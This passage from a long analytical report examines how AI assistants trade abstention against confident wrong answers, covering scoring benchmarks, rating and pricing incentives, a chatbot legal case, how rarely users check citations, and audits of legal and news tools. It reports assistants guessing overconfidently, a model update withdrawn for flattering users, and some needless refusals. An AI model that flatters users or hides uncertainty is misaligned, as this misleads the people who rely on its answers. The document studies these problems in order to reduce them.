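Kalai and colleagues' four models abstained more as the stated threshold rose, with one exception, but still answered too often at 0.75 and 0.9. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found almost no such change in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*. They told ten models that a right answer earned 1 point and an error lost between 0.1 and 100, and asked each model to state its confidence. Answering is worthwhile only at 91% confidence or more when the penalty is 10, and at 99% or more when it is 100. Even as the penalty rose, the models answered nearly every question on HLE, and their stated confidence changed little.

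GPT-5 nano is the clearest case. At penalties of 10 or more, its confidence on HLE averaged 51%, but only 19% of its decisions were consistent with its stated confidence. Telling the models to use their confidence when deciding made almost no difference.

Wang and colleagues then ignored the models' decisions and applied the correct threshold to the models' stated confidence. These are average HLE scores at penalties of 10 or more, divided by one plus the penalty to make them comparable.

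| Model | The model decides | An outside threshold decides |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 nano | −0.688 | −0.004 |
| GPT-5 mini | −0.537 | −0.087 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | −0.795 | −0.115 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | −0.517 | −0.169 |

The outside threshold raised all ten models' scores, but none reached zero, the score for declining every question. Gemini 3 Flash stated an average confidence of 89% on questions it mostly got wrong, and no threshold can help much until someone recalibrates confidence figures like these. On GPQA Diamond, a science test on which the models did much better, most scores were already positive and the threshold raised them slightly.

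It isn't clear why the two studies disagree. Wang and colleagues gave the models only the penalty and left them to work out the threshold, whereas Kalai and colleagues stated the threshold. But when Kalai and colleagues worded the rule as a penalty in a small side test, the results were similar to those of their main test. Wang and colleagues' models were also mostly smaller and cheaper, and Moon's small open models barely reacted even to a stated threshold. Capability may explain the disagreement, though none of these studies isolates it. An operator shouldn't assume that telling its assistant about the penalty for errors will make it careful.

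### AA-Omniscience and its 50% threshold

In *AA-Omniscience* (2025), Jackson, Keating and colleagues introduced one of the few prominent benchmarks that subtract points for errors. Their company, Artificial Analysis, compares AI models and runs the test. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, the current version has 3,000 questions on 42 topics, which models answer without tools. The net score adds one point for each right answer, subtracts one for each error and ignores abstentions. If a model has probability p of being right, answering has an expected score of p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is positive when p is above 50%. This is Kalai and colleagues' rule with t = 0.5, which is a low confidence threshold for a question about someone's pay.

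The results in Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a version launched in October 2026, have a different leader on each measure.

- Gemini 4 Carbon has the highest net score (54), ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 (48) and Claude Fable 5.1 (46).
- Claude Fable 5.1 is the most accurate, with 68% of all questions right.
- Gemini 4 Argon has the lowest hallucination rate (4%), followed by Gemini 4 Carbon (11%).

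The hallucination rate is the share of errors among the questions a model didn't get right. Fable's accuracy and net score imply that it got about 22% of all questions wrong, which is a hallucination rate of about 69%. So Fable, the most accurate model, is far from the best at declining. We can also use the published figures to estimate roughly how the ranking would change with the penalty if the models kept answering the same questions.

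| Points lost per error | Claude Fable 5.1 | Gemini 4 Carbon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (accuracy) | 68 | about 59 |
| 1 (net score) | 46 | 54 |
| 3 | about 2 | about 45 |
| 9 | about −130 | about 18 |

A model that declined every question would have a hallucination rate of 0%, so a low rate doesn't prove good judgement. Gemini 4 Argon's net score is outside the top three, so it can have answered at most about 48% of the questions correctly. Some of its abstentions may have been needless, and the hallucination rate doesn't count those.

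A model can guess less without becoming less accurate. Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had a hallucination rate of 51%, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no loss of accuracy. But a net score can rise even when a model guesses more. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 costs well below Fable 5* notes that Opus 5 scored 7 points higher than Opus 4.8, although its hallucination rate rose by 14 points to 50%.

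These models had no documents, so the test measures whether they abstain when they can't answer correctly from memory. A grounded assistant has to detect when a handbook doesn't contain the answer, and a model could be good at one task and bad at the other.

### How ratings carry the bias into training

Developers also train models on human judgements. Usually, people compare two responses to the same prompt, a second model learns to predict which one they prefer, and developers then train the assistant to produce responses that the second model scores highly.

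How far this favours guessing depends on how often the raters notice errors. Suppose they prefer a right answer to an abstention and an abstention to an error they notice, but take an unnoticed error for a right answer. If they notice a share q of errors, an answer loses to an abstention with probability (1 − p)q. It wins more than half of the comparisons when:

p > 1 − 1/(2q)

If raters notice every error, the threshold for answering is 50%. If they notice 60% of errors, the threshold falls to 17%, and if they notice fewer than half, they will usually prefer even an answer that is certain to be wrong to an abstention. Real users may judge abstentions even more harshly. Participants in a study by Nahar and colleagues rated them below false answers.

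In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users. The company later said that it had added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and that this had probably weakened the part of the training that kept flattery in check. The episode had little to do with abstention, but users press the same thumbs-down button when an assistant declines to answer.

Developers can reduce the bias by showing raters the source passages, which raises q. They can also use satisfaction only to choose between responses that have passed a factual check, and not to decide whether to answer.

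### When a wrong answer counts as a resolution

Customer support teams often judge an assistant by its resolution rate, the share of conversations it finishes without a person, or its deflection rate, the share of questions it keeps away from staff. Some vendors charge by the same measure. When Intercom began selling Fin in 2023, it charged $0.99 per resolution. A conversation counted as resolved if the customer said the answer had helped, or if they left after Fin's last answer without asking for more help.

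The second condition counts a customer's silence as success. Customers go silent when an answer works, but also when they believe a false one, give up or phone instead. The vendor earns nothing for a handoff under such terms, even if it was the right thing to do.

This comparison of two imaginary assistants over 1,000 conversations assumes that two-thirds of the customers who get a wrong answer leave without challenging it and the rest end up with staff.

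| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| Right answers | 810 | 735 |
| Wrong answers | 90 | 15 |
| Declined and passed to staff | 100 | 250 |
| Wrong answers nobody challenges | 60 | 10 |
| Counted as resolved | 870 | 745 |
| Vendor's income at $0.99 each | $861.30 | $737.55 |

Assistant A makes six times as many errors as Assistant B and earns its vendor $123.75 more. About 40% of the extra income comes from wrong answers that nobody challenged. With a penalty of three points per error, B would outscore A by 690 to 540.

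A flat fee per conversation would remove the vendor's reason to prefer A, but the operator might still prefer it because it sends less work to staff. The vendor and the operator both have some reason to care about errors that someone discovers, since customers may complain and operators may change vendors.

### What errors cost the operator: *Moffatt v. Air Canada*

Moffatt's conversation with the airline's chatbot would probably have counted as resolved, because he believed its answer about the bereavement fare and bought a ticket. The answer linked to the airline's page on bereavement travel, but that page contradicted it by ruling out claims for the discount after the trip.

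Air Canada argued that the customer could have found the correct rule by following the link. The tribunal also understood the airline to be suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. It rejected both arguments, holding that the airline was responsible for all the information on its website and that a customer had no reason to check one part of the site against another. The award came to $812.02, including interest and tribunal fees.

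That is a small sum, and the tribunal's decisions don't bind the courts. An operator's expected cost from an error depends mostly on how many customers bring claims. Suppose an abstention costs $6 in staff time, a wrong answer costs the customer $650, and the operator pays only when the customer brings a claim and wins.

| Share of wronged customers who recover their loss | Operator's average cost per error | Threshold under Chow's rule |
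|---|---|---|
| 1 in 200 | $3.25 | None; any answer is cheaper than an abstention |
| 1 in 20 | $32.50 | 82% |
| All of them | $650 | 99% |

In the first row, an operator that counts only its own costs would show every draft, however doubtful, and its customers would bear nearly all the loss. The figures leave out legal fees and bad publicity. Air Canada's dispute made news around the world, which must have hurt the company more than the award did. But most errors never make the news, so an operator can't rely on rare scandals to set a sensible threshold. It could refund any customer who relied on a wrong answer, which would move it towards the bottom row.

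### The objection that users will leave

An operator who accepts all of this may still fear losing users to a product that always answers, and the fear has some basis. One AVA user said they would turn to Google if the system repeatedly abstained. Kalai and colleagues observe that developers are slower to adopt methods for reducing hallucinations because these methods often lower accuracy.

The evidence doesn't show how many users would leave. AVA's trial had no comparison group using a version that always answered, and the participants in Nahar and colleagues' experiment had no subscription to cancel.

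Wrong answers can also drive users away, so the calculation should include customers lost to wrong answers as well as to abstentions. For example, if each customer is worth $300 and one in 500 abstentions loses a customer, each abstention costs another $0.60. If one in 50 wrong answers loses a customer, each wrong answer costs another $6. Together, these costs raise the threshold in the middle row of the last table from 82% to 83%. These rates are invented, and an operator would have to measure its own, but it can't justify a lower threshold by counting only the users who leave over abstentions.

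Many abstentions are also avoidable, as the drop in AVA's rate after its collection grew suggests.

The objection is strongest for general consumer chatbots, where people can switch in seconds and may never discover that an answer was false. It is weaker for a staff assistant, because employees can't choose a different one, although they can ask a general chatbot without access to the handbook. The company also has to deal with the consequences when someone plans their leave around a wrong answer.

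### Measures that would treat abstention fairly

A benchmark can publish scores at several penalties for wrong answers, so that buyers can look at the one that best matches the harm an error would do them. Kalai and colleagues acknowledge that stating the penalty in the prompt has a drawback, because real users seldom say how sure they need the system to be. Some tests should therefore leave the penalty out and check whether the model can judge from the question how serious an error would be.

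Moon argues that evaluations should report the abstention rate, whether decisions follow the stated threshold, and which questions the model answers. Checking individual questions can reveal failures that averages hide. For example, a model that declines a question at one threshold should not answer it at a stricter one, but one of Moon's models did so on 40% of the questions.

Evaluators also have to decide what counts as declining. Under one of Moon's prompts, the model said in its first sentence that it was abstaining in 12.7% of replies, and it abstained without saying so there in another 7.7%. A program that looked only for an opening "I don't know" would have missed more than a third of the abstentions.

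An operator can replace the resolution rate with the share of conversations that ended in a right answer or a justified abstention. People have to check the conversations, but a random sample is enough. The sample should include conversations that the customer left, because errors go unnoticed there, and those in which the system declined to answer, because some of those abstentions will have been needless.

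Prices can follow the same principle. Suppose a vendor earns f for each answer that closes a conversation and h for each handoff. The operator audits a share a of the answers, and the vendor pays back k for every error the audit finds. Answering then earns the vendor more than handing over when:

p > 1 − (f − h)/(ak)

If a vendor earns $1 per answer and $0.50 per handoff, and repays $40 for each wrong answer found in an audit of 5% of answers, it earns more by answering than by handing off only when the answer is more than 75% likely to be correct. That threshold falls to 50% if handoffs earn nothing, and without the audit every guess is profitable. If a handoff earns as much as an answer, the vendor does best by declining every question, so the contract should also withhold the fee for handoffs that the audit finds needless.

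## Whether users check sources, and designs that make checking easier

An operator can audit a sample of answers, but a reader usually has only the citation to check an answer against. Citations often point to passages that don't support the claim, so they protect readers only if somebody checks the cited passages.

### How often people open a source

In a small study published in April 2026, Ouyang and Narechania had 12 undergraduates use nine conversational systems to answer questions such as why leaves change colour in autumn. Participants had to study each answer and judge its accuracy. The researchers did not mention references, but recorded how often participants hovered over or clicked them.

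Hovering and clicking rates both stayed below 25% on every system. ChatGPT had the highest, at about 22% for hovering and 12% for clicking. Satisfaction was still high, mostly above 4 on a five-point scale, and it stayed high even for Qwen, whose references had scored worst for accuracy in a separate part of the study. Twelve students are too few to rank the systems, but the low overall rates are notable because these students had been asked to judge accuracy, and most chatbot users are not.

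Logs from real use show even less clicking. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) analysed the browsing of 900 US adults throughout March 2025. About 18% of their Google searches produced an AI Overview, a summary at the top of the results that cites its sources. People clicked a cited source in about 1% of their visits to those pages. They ended their browsing session on 26% of pages with an overview, compared with 16% of pages without one. The true click rate may be a little higher than 1%, because the researchers counted only the first three sources and didn't collect the overviews until April, by which time some may have changed.

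We might expect researchers to check sources more than other users do. In *Understanding Usage and Engagement in AI-Powered Scientific Research Tools*, Haddad, Bareket and colleagues (2026) released logs from Asta, the Allen Institute for AI's research assistant. One of Asta's tools writes literature reports in which clicking a citation opens a card with supporting excerpts and a link to the paper. Search Engine Roundtable's *Google AI Mode & AI Overview Click Through Rates Aren't All Bad* (December 2026) used a different kind of record, pooling new Google data held by the owners of about ten websites.

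| Setting | What was counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Students judging ChatGPT's answers | Clicks on references | About 12% |
| Google searches by US adults | Visits to a page with an AI Overview that led to a click on a cited source | About 1% |
| Asta's literature reports | Reports with at least one click through to a cited paper | 3.8% to 5.5% |
| Websites in Google's AI features | Clicks per appearance of a link | 0.15% |

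These rates aren't directly comparable. The last one is low partly because a page can show many links, and one site supplied 93% of the appearances. MarTech's *Almost no one is clicking on ChatGPT links* gives a similar figure for ChatGPT, 0.69% for one popular page, but that figure comes from a leaked file of uncertain origin.

People also click for reasons other than checking. In Asta, the 5.5% was for reports that an AI judge rated good and the 3.8% for those rated poor, the reverse of what we would expect if people clicked mainly out of suspicion. Many probably just wanted to read the paper. Search Engine Roundtable also quotes an analysis of more than 30 sites in which links to giveaways often had click rates of 13–21%, while definitions and pages with a single fact were among the lowest. The number of weeks of parental leave is a single fact, so an employee who gets it from a staff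 assistant has little reason to click except to verify it.

People say they check sources more often than the logs suggest. *Unreliable AI answers are 'good enough' for most users of platforms* (Reeves, 2026) reports a British survey by the pollster Ipsos in which 26% of ChatGPT users said they would click at least one link to a media source in a response, and 34% said so for a Google search with an AI Overview. The survey and the American logs cover different people and kinds of link, but that seems unlikely to explain the whole gap between 34% and 1%. Vendors seem to know how rarely people click. *Court Filing Quotes OpenAI Engineer* (Southern, 2026) reports that a court brief quotes an OpenAI engineer as saying that users "won't click" links.

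### What a citation does when nobody opens it

A citation can change what people believe even if they never look at the source. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) invited 303 people to ask a chatbot ten questions each, on anything they liked. ChatGPT wrote the answers, which the researchers cut to three sentences. Some participants saw no citations, some saw one and some saw five. Of those who saw citations, some got links from a web search on the answer, and the rest got irrelevant links taken from earlier participants' questions. Hovering over a citation number showed the web address.

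Participants rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. The average was 7.73 with no citations, 8.10 with one and 8.17 with five, and the difference between one and five was not significant. In a regression that controlled for age, politics and other traits, relevant citations raised trust by 0.39 points compared with no citations. Random citations still raised it by about 0.13 points, 0.27 less than relevant ones.

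According to the paper's abstract, citations increased trust even when they were random, but a gain of 0.13 is small compared with the uncertainty in the estimates. The analysis also treats ten ratings from one person as ratings from ten people, which makes every estimate look more precise than it is.

Participants hovered over a citation in 9.8% of the answers that had citations (193 of 1,976). Of the people who saw citations, 42% did this at least once. The share was 58% with five citations and 25% with one, although five numbers on a line are also easier to hover over by accident.

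Checking citations was correlated with lower trust, as Ding and colleagues had predicted from the philosopher Annette Baier's idea that trusting someone means not monitoring them. The causation could run either way. People may check a citation because they already doubt the answer, or they may begin to doubt it after seeing an irrelevant web address. Checked answers with random citations had an average trust rating of 7.55, which was not significantly different from the rating for answers with no citations. Seeing a random address also didn't noticeably lower people's trust in the answers that followed.

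In a larger experiment, reported in *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed 4,927 Americans AI search results on subjects such as inflation and vaccines. References raised trust, and broken or invented ones raised it as much as valid ones. Ding and colleagues' random links probably did worse because some were obviously about another subject. Readers don't get that clue from an invented reference with a suitable title, and a real handbook paragraph that doesn't quite support the claim is even harder to recognise as a bad reference.

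Readers can have good reason to trust a reference they haven't read. A human writer who cites a source invites readers to check it and risks embarrassment if it doesn't support the claim, so careful writers cite more than careless ones. Suppose a reader thinks an answer is 80% likely to be right, and believes that right answers are twice as likely as wrong ones to have a citation. Seeing a citation doubles the odds from 4:1 to 8:1, which raises the probability to 89%. But if an assistant attaches a citation to every answer, citations are equally common on right and wrong answers, so just seeing one should leave the reader's estimate at 80%.

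The name of the source can have a stronger effect. The Brussels Times' *Only 25% of AI users verify source from chatbots despite hallucinations* reports on the same British survey as Reeves. In that survey, 90% of people would believe a chatbot's answer if they recognised its source as trustworthy, compared with 25% if they considered the source neither trustworthy nor untrustworthy. Most employees presumably consider their company handbook highly trustworthy, so they will be especially likely to believe a wrong answer that cites it.

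### When a check is worth making

Skipping a check can be sensible. Suppose an answer has probability p of being right, a check has probability q of catching an error if there is one, and believing an error causes a loss L. The check then prevents an average loss of (1 − p)qL, and is worth making if the user values the time and effort it takes at less than that.

With p at 0.95, q at 0.8 and L at 100, the limit is 0.05 × 0.8 × 100 = 4. If the employee has to open the handbook, find the section and read it, the check might take 6 units of effort, and a sensible person skips it. If the paragraph appears beside the answer and reading it takes 1 unit, the check is worth making. The limit changes with p, q and L.

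| What changes | p | q | L | Highest cost worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 0.95 | 0.8 | 100 | 4 |
| A more accurate assistant | 0.99 | 0.8 | 100 | 0.8 |
| A source the reader can't interpret | 0.95 | 0.2 | 100 | 1 |
| A decision with ten times as much at stake | 0.95 | 0.8 | 1,000 | 40 |

The second row implies that a more accurate assistant can leave employees believing just as many false answers. Suppose each check takes one unit of time. With the less accurate assistant, employees check all 1,000 answers and catch 40 of the 50 errors, so 10 get through. With the more accurate one, checking is no longer worthwhile, and all 10 of its errors get through. Employees are still better off with the more accurate assistant, because they no longer spend time on 1,000 checks.

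People decide whether to check an answer based on how reliable they think it is, so a citation meant to allow checking can reduce it. If a familiar citation makes an employee think a 95% reliable answer is 99% reliable, they will skip a check that was worth four times the effort.

Some people do seem to consider the stakes when deciding how much to trust an answer. Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025), in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, surveyed 192 people, mostly in Germany and Switzerland, about their use of ChatGPT and similar tools. About 11% said they adjusted their trust to the situation. One wrote, "If it's ok to be wrong, then I trust the information 100%", and put their trust at 70–80% when the information had to be correct. The survey relied on self-reports, so it doesn't show whether people acted this way.

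The model leaves out losses to people other than the user. An HR officer who forwards a wrong answer about pay may lose nothing, while the employee who relies on it loses a week's wages. The officer's L is then too low, so even a quick check may not seem worthwhile.

### Putting the evidence beside the claim

The simplest way to make checking easier is to display the source sentence next to the claim. Some citation features already return the exact text, so this takes little extra work. Asta's excerpt cards come close, since users can open them with one click and don't have to search through the paper. Haddad and colleagues found that the rate at which users opened these cards was 27% higher, in relative terms, on their fourth query than on their first. New users may not realise that the citations open anything. An assistant could show the first quotation already open so that people learn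 it is there.

A short quotation can make a check less thorough, for instance by omitting a heading or a condition. Suppose it lowers q from 0.8 to 0.6, so that the check is worth 3 instead of 4. If the check takes only 1 unit of effort, people will make it and gain 2 on average. The more thorough check takes 6 units, so they skip it and gain nothing. The quotation should still link to the full paragraph for anyone who needs more.

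The passage has to be short enough to read but long enough to settle the question. *Bolt-on, Verifiable Provenance for LLM-Powered Data Processing* (2026) describes a system called BLIP that looks for the smallest part of a document that supports an answer. Eight people judged that its selections held the right amount of information 82% of the time, well above the rate for passages from ordinary retrieval. Even the smallest sufficient passage was sometimes long and hard to interpret. One participant said it helped a lot to highlight sentences in the passage and show which part of the answer each one supported.

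For the parental leave question, that could mean opening the handbook at paragraph 7.2 with "four weeks a year per child" highlighted in one colour and the sentence on pay in another. Each claim in the answer would be highlighted in the same colour as its source. An employee could then compare a few words in the answer with a few words in the handbook, instead of reading a page to find out why the assistant cited it.

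*PaperTrail* (2026) describes an interface that splits an answer into separate claims and shows matching evidence from the source papers for each. This design would help users spot the unsupported claim in an answer such as "You can take up to four weeks this year, unpaid", where a single link supports only the number of weeks. They would see a quotation beside "four weeks" and an empty space beside "unpaid".

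*User-Centric Evidence Ranking for Attribution and Fact Verification* (2026) proposes ordering the passages that bear on a claim so that the most useful come first and readers can stop once they have seen enough. This saves reading, but a reader can stop before reaching a condition that changes the answer. The system should therefore show a rule together with its exceptions, and rank evidence against the claim as highly as evidence for it.

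Better displays also make checking harder to measure. Another of Asta's tools lists papers with a short summary of each, and clicks through to the papers fell by 24% over a user's first four queries. Haddad and colleagues think this is because the list already gave people enough context. An employee who reads a quotation beside the answer also leaves no click in the log. An operator could instead ask staff to review a set of answers, some contradicted by the quotation beside them, and count how many errors staff report. The operator should tell participants afterwards which answers were false.

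### Marks on weak claims

Even when every claim has a quotation beside it, readers must decide which quotations to read. *Spatial Visual Analytics for Multi-Document Summary Verification* (2026) criticizes ChatGPT and Google's NotebookLM for linking statements to source material without showing which statements are most likely to be wrong. A product could use a verifier's scores to flag those statements.

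Suppose an answer has ten claims, each 95% likely to be right on average. Checking a claim takes 6 units of effort, a missed error does harm equal to 100 units (L), and a check catches an error with probability 0.8 (q). If the reader can't tell which claims are doubtful, a check prevents only 4 units of expected harm, so none is worth making. If a verifier marks two claims that are each only 80% likely to be right, the other eight are each 98.75% likely to be right. A check then prevents 16 units of expected harm on a marked claim and 1 on an unmarked claim. Checking only the marked claims takes 12 units of effort and prevents 32 units of expected harm. It catches 64% of the expected errors with a fifth of the effort needed to check all ten claims.

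This depends on people checking when they see a mark. *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, presented at a conference in June 2026) tested whether they do. The 192 participants each answered eight hard medical questions with help from an AI model, which got four right and four wrong. Before answering, participants could open links in the AI's answer or use a search panel beside it.

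Everyone saw the same AI answers, but the interface differed in whether and how it showed the model's uncertainty. One group saw no indication of uncertainty. A second saw one score for the whole answer, shown as a bar. A third saw a diagram that split the answer into a central claim and the arguments for and against it, with a score for each. The last group saw the text with each word shaded by how uncertain the model was about it.

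| Uncertainty shown for | Agreed with the AI | Outside checking, compared with no display | Confidence in own answer (out of 5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 67.4% | | 4.25 |
| The whole answer | 65.7% | No significant fall | 4.09 |
| Each reasoning step | 66.9% | Fewer link clicks and web searches | 3.96 |
| Each word | 73.0% | No significant fall | 4.16 |

None of the displays increased checking overall. With the diagram, the odds of clicking a link were 0.42 times the odds with no display, and for running a web search the ratio was 0.81. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that people used the diagram as a substitute for checking. It set out arguments on both sides and gave them numbers, which can look like the result of an investigation, but the numbers came from the same model that wrote the answer.

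Word-level shading instead increased agreement with the AI, although half of the AI's answers were wrong. Some participants found that the shading guided their attention, while others called it visual noise. A model's uncertainty about a word often has little to do with the facts, since the model may only be choosing between "usually" and "normally". Unshaded words may also have looked verified.

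The whole-answer score and the diagram both made people less confident in their own answers, but none of the displays significantly changed accuracy. Checking often didn't reveal the error because the sources were hard to interpret, so q in the model was low. One participant described verifying carefully through web search and feeling very confident, but got only half of the yes-or-no questions right, no better than guessing.

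The study can't fully separate the effect of the level of detail from other differences between the displays. A bar, a diagram and shaded text look different, and the word-level scores were calculated differently. Checking was also much more common than in ordinary use. Even without an uncertainty display, participants reported using the links for about half of the questions, probably because the questions were medical and the search panel was in plain view.

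Li and Aral found a similar result with coloured highlights in search answers. Highlighting lowered trust whether it marked only low-confidence text or both high- and low-confidence text. People also clicked less and spent less time on the results, so their lower trust didn't lead them to look further into the answer.

Neither experiment tested marks based on the evidence for a claim. A staff assistant could put "No handbook paragraph found for this" beside the claim that leave is unpaid. From that mark, unlike from a score of 62%, the employee can learn what is missing and what to do about it. Such marks might work better for that reason, but an operator should test whether people check the marked claims and whether they stop checking the rest.

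### Checks that users can't skip

A product can also require a check before the user exports or sends an answer. For example, legal software could keep a brief locked until the lawyer has opened every case it cites. Lawyers already have a duty to check, and courts have penalised many who didn't, so the duty alone isn't enough.

Cognitive forcing functions are design features that interrupt quick acceptance of AI advice. Villavicencio and colleagues list them among the ways to improve people's reliance on AI, citing *To trust or to think*, a 2021 experiment by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos. The experiment tested three versions, in which people had to make their own decision before seeing the AI's suggestion, wait for it, or ask for it. These reduced overreliance, the acceptance of wrong suggestions, compared with showing explanations. But people gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced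 it most. None of the versions made people open a source, so the experiment is only indirect evidence about required citation checks.

The cost model shows why people resent required checks. If every answer requires a check that takes 6 units of effort and prevents 4 units of loss, users spend 600 units on 100 answers to avoid losing 400. They are right to consider most of that effort wasted. A required check makes more sense when L is large, as with a letter about redundancy pay that goes to 500 employees, or when the loss falls on someone other than the person sending the answer.

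Suppose an HR officer sends 20 letters a day, each with three factual claims, and checking a claim takes 30 seconds. Checking every claim takes half an hour a day. If the software requires a check on only the weakest claim in each letter, the required checks take ten minutes, but the other 40 claims go out unchecked unless the officer chooses to check them.

A required click is also easy to make without reading. If the officer has to tick "I have checked the source" on every letter, they will soon do it automatically, and q will fall close to zero while the annoyance remains. A better check requires information that only a reader of the source could supply. The software could show the handbook paragraph, hide the figure in the draft letter, and ask the officer to type the number of weeks on full pay. If that number differs from the hidden figure, the software would hold the letter until the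 officer resolves the difference.

Such a check works for numbers, dates and eligibility conditions, but it is harder to design for a claim such as "managers will normally agree to a request". For a claim like this, the software could ask the officer to select the words in the paragraph that support it. An officer who can't find any could delete the claim or pass it to the person responsible for the policy. Doing either should take no longer than approving the claim, because an officer with 15 letters left to send will tend to choose the quickest option.

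## Evidence on harm from confident wrong answers

Researchers seldom record the losses that wrong answers cause. Most count the wrong answers, and a few also test whether people believe them. Nobody records the losses that people prevent, as an HR officer may do by catching a wrong figure in a letter to an employee.

### From a wrong answer to a loss

Suppose the staff assistant tells an employee that parental leave is unpaid, although the company pays for the first week. The error leads to a loss in four steps:

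1. The assistant shows the wrong answer.
2. The employee accepts it.
3. The employee decides not to take the leave.
4. The employee loses a week off on full pay.

Needless abstentions cause losses too. If the handbook contains the pay rule and the assistant declines anyway, the employee may still decide against the leave. The average harm per question is therefore:

w × a × d × L + u × M

Here w is the share of questions that get a confident wrong answer, a is the share of those answers that users accept, d is the share of accepted errors that lead to a bad decision, and L is the average loss from such a decision. u is the share of questions on which the system withholds a useful answer, and M is the average loss each time it does.

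Suppose employees ask 1,000 questions and get 60 confident wrong answers. They accept 45 of them, and 18 of those lead to bad decisions that cost £200 on average, or £3,600 in all. The assistant also withholds 50 useful answers at a cost of £10 each, which brings the total to £4,100. An audit of the answers would find the 60 errors but would not show how many employees accepted, which decisions they affected or what those decisions cost.

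Product audits measure w and sometimes the share of questions the product declines. Experiments with volunteers measure a and occasionally d, using hypothetical decisions. Legal cases such as *Moffatt v. Air Canada* each document L for one person.

Some reports of harm don't show how wrong answers led to it. OECD's *AI Chatbots Nearly Double Rate of Misinformation Spread in One Year* (2025), an entry in a public AI incident monitor that doesn't represent official OECD views, classes chatbots' false answers as harm to communities. It relies on an audit in which the auditors asked the questions themselves, so it doesn't show that anyone believed the answers.

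### Legal research tools in 2024

Between March and May 2024, Magesh and colleagues tested three commercial tools on more than 200 legal questions and graded the responses by hand. They counted a response as hallucinated if it contained a false statement or wrongly claimed that a source supported a statement. Incomplete responses either didn't address the question or lacked proper citations, so not all of them are abstentions. The last column is calculated from the others.

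| Tool | Accurate | Incomplete | Hallucinated | Hallucinated, as a share of direct answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lexis+ AI | 65% | 18% | 17% | 21% |
| Westlaw AI-Assisted Research | 42% | 25% | 33% | 44% |
| Ask Practical Law AI | 20% | 62% | about 18% | about 47% |

Ask Practical Law AI left by far the most questions without a proper answer, yet 47% of the answers it did give contained a hallucination. Its incomplete responses probably spared users some errors, since it hallucinated on 18% of all questions and would have done so on 47% if it had answered every question at the same error rate. But a lawyer who received an answer had no more reason to trust it than one from Westlaw.

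Ask Practical Law AI searched only articles by its publisher's own lawyers, while the other two tools could search court decisions and statutes. Many of its incomplete responses were therefore probably due to its small collection of documents rather than a cautious threshold for answering.

Longer answers also have more room for mistakes, and Westlaw's averaged 350 words while Lexis+ AI's averaged 219. If errors were spread evenly through the text, a Westlaw answer cut to 219 words would contain a hallucination about 30% of the time. Length could therefore account for more than half of the gap in hallucination rates between the two tools.

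All three tools hallucinated less than GPT-4, which had no legal database. But the researchers told GPT-4 not to hedge unless absolutely necessary, so the comparison doesn't show how often it would hallucinate if it were free to decline.

Westlaw's tool sometimes stated a rule from an overruled case without citing the case. Magesh and colleagues suspect that the system suppresses citations to decisions it has flagged as bad law. This safeguard may have made errors harder to catch, because a lawyer who saw the citation could have looked up the case and found the flag.

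These tools have changed since 2024, so the percentages describe an earlier generation of products. In medicine, Zhang and colleagues' 2026 test of 14 models on clinical guidelines also measured the first step, but in a research setting rather than in products used in clinics.

### AI search and news assistants

In February 2025, the Tow Center for Digital Journalism gave eight AI search tools excerpts from 200 news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and web address. Columbia Journalism Review's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem* reports that the tools answered more than 60% of the 1,600 queries incorrectly. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3.

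ChatGPT misidentified 134 of the 200 articles and never declined to answer. It signalled doubt in only 15 responses, so at least 119 of its wrong answers carried no warning. Copilot declined more questions than it answered. No publisher in the sample had blocked Copilot's crawler, the program that collects web pages, so Copilot could in principle have found every article. Many of its abstentions were therefore probably unnecessary.

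The task was unusual, and the researchers ran each query only once. They also chose excerpts for which a Google search returned the original article in its first three results. Anyone looking for an article could have found it more reliably with Google, which limits the harm these errors would do in practice.

The European Broadcasting Union (EBU) and the BBC ran a larger audit using questions that people had actually asked. For the EBU's *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), 22 public broadcasters in 18 countries tested the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. Journalists rated 2,709 responses from late May and early June 2025 without knowing which assistant had written them, according to DW.

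| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Overall, 45% of responses had a significant issue and 20% had a significant problem with accuracy. The accuracy figures for all four assistants fell between 18% and 22%, although Gemini had significant issues more than twice as often as the others. Most of Gemini's additional issues were missing or faulty sources. These make an answer harder to check, but a true answer with a missing link does less harm than a false one, so the first column is a poor ranking of the assistants by likely harm.

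Some of the errors were about the law. Perplexity stated that Czech law prohibits surrogacy, when the law doesn't regulate it. Gemini told the BBC's testers that buying disposable vapes would become illegal in Britain, when the ban covered only their sale and supply. Someone could make a bad decision based on either answer, but the audit wasn't designed to find out whether anyone did.

The set-up may have caused some of the faults. Each question began with a request to use the broadcaster's own material where possible, which could push an assistant towards a poor source. The broadcasters also have an interest in the result, because they compete with AI assistants for readers and want more control over the use of their work.

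*Jak sztuczna inteligencja przeinacza wiadomości. Analiza PBC* (Markowska, 2026) reports similar results from a repeat of the exercise in Polish in January 2026. In May 2026, the start-up Forum AI published a test of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok on more than 3,100 questions. The Straits Times' *Chatbots struggle with news accuracy and sourcing ahead of US midterms* reports that nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained a factual error, and that the answers with the strongest-looking citations were the most likely to contain one. Forum AI graded the answers with its own AI model, so any grading errors would affect these rates.

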